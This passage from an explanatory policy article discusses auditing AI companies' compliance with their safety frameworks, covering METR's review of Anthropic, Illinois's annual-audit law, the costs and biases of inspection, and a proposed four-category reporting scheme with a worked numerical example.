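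A question can stay open even after reviewers have seen the records, because nobody knows how to measure what is in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science behind it. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

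Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, so METR can report that something could not be determined, and its verdict of "plausible" comes close to that. However, METR assessed risk and did not go through Anthropic's framework provision by provision, so its results do not give a compliance rate.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require something closer to a compliance review. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must comply with their own frameworks from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow those frameworks and meet related duties, such as publishing reports on new models. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has a similar audit requirement,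 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may, however, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

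The auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and explain the audit's methods and the nature of the information it relied on. The Act neither requires nor forbids a finding of "could not be determined". It tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors who lack sufficient evidence can decline to give an opinion, and AI auditors may be able to do the same.

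Much will depend on how auditors use that freedom. A company could meet every deadline in its framework while nobody could tell whether its testing was "appropriate". A single verdict of substantial compliance would cover both the deadlines and the testing. If auditors give that verdict whenever they cannot prove a breach, their reports will still be biased in favour of vague provisions, even though they have seen the company's files.

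### What access costs

Every outsider with sensitive information is another possible source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. METR (2026) reported two near misses of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

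Reviews also take money and managers' and lawyers' time. Some of this burden is the same however narrow the review is, so smaller companies may struggle to manage one.

Reviewers may depend on the companies they review. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep a large client, although concern for its reputation is a reason to be strict. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and partly because staff at the two organisations have social ties. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The Illinois law prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

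An auditor's dependence on its client probably does the most damage where a commitment is vaguely worded. A lenient auditor would find it hard to overlook a missed deadline but could easily accept the client's view of what was "appropriate". Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Precise rules can also go out of date. Homewood and colleagues note that rigid controls could make a company slower to respond to new risks. Even if the test in the rewritten clause separates dangerous models from harmless ones today, every model might score above 50 percent in two years. The company would then have to consult experts about every model or change the rule, and changing it would make compliance harder to compare from year to year.

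### Why inspected companies may look worse

Suppose two companies each have 100 vague provisions and break 40 of them. Outsiders detect 10 percent of the breaches, so a study records four for each company. The next year, one company lets inspectors in and also becomes more careful, breaking 25 provisions instead of 40. The inspectors detect 80 percent of these breaches, so the study records 20. The other company still breaks 40 and admits no inspectors, and the study again records four.

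The first company now breaks far fewer provisions than its rival, but its recorded breaches have risen fivefold. Ranking the two by recorded breaches would punish the first company for opening its files, and other companies would learn to keep theirs closed.

Inspection can also distort the compliance record. If employees know when a review is coming, they may follow the rules only while it lasts, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". Inspectors may also become stricter about vague provisions as they gain experience, much as human rights monitors seem to have widened what they counted as torture. Researchers could check whether inspectors have become stricter by asking current ones to rescore some old cases without seeing the original verdicts.

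### Reporting four results

Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, as EconoTimes reported. A compliance study could avoid much of this difficulty by giving each provision one of four results:

- **Kept:** the evidence shows that the company did what the text required.
- **Broken:** the evidence shows that it fell short.
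- **No evidence:** there is too little evidence to show what the company did.
- **Unsettled wording:** the conduct is clear enough, but informed readers disagree about whether it met the text.

The study should count these separately for precise and vague provisions, classified in advance. Researchers should also list the kinds of information they saw and leave out provisions that did not apply. A case that lacks both evidence and clear wording belongs under "no evidence" until someone learns the facts.

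The table again uses the invented company with 20 precise and 20 vague promises. It compares what researchers might report from public evidence with what they might report about the same conduct after an inspection.

| | Kept | Broken | No evidence | Unsettled wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precise, public evidence** | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Precise, after inspection** | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Vague, public evidence** | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
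| **Vague, after inspection** | 9 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The inspectors settled seven of the nine vague cases that had lacked evidence. In the other two, they learned what the company had done but could not agree on whether it was enough, so the number of cases left unsettled by disagreement rose. A study that counted every undecided case as kept would report a fall from 95 to 80 percent for the vague promises and from 75 to 70 percent for the precise ones, although the company had not changed its behaviour.

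Publishing both sets of results would prevent that mistake, because readers could compare the results based on public evidence from one year to the next. It would also give researchers a rough estimate of the detection rate, without the statistical assumptions of detection-controlled estimation. In this example, public evidence revealed five of the six known breaches of precise promises (83 percent) but only one of the four known breaches of vague ones (25 percent).

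A real estimate would need many more provisions than this. Inspectors also miss some breaches, so the true detection rates for public evidence would probably be lower than estimated. Researchers could apply the estimates to companies that refuse inspection, but only cautiously, since those companies may have more to hide.
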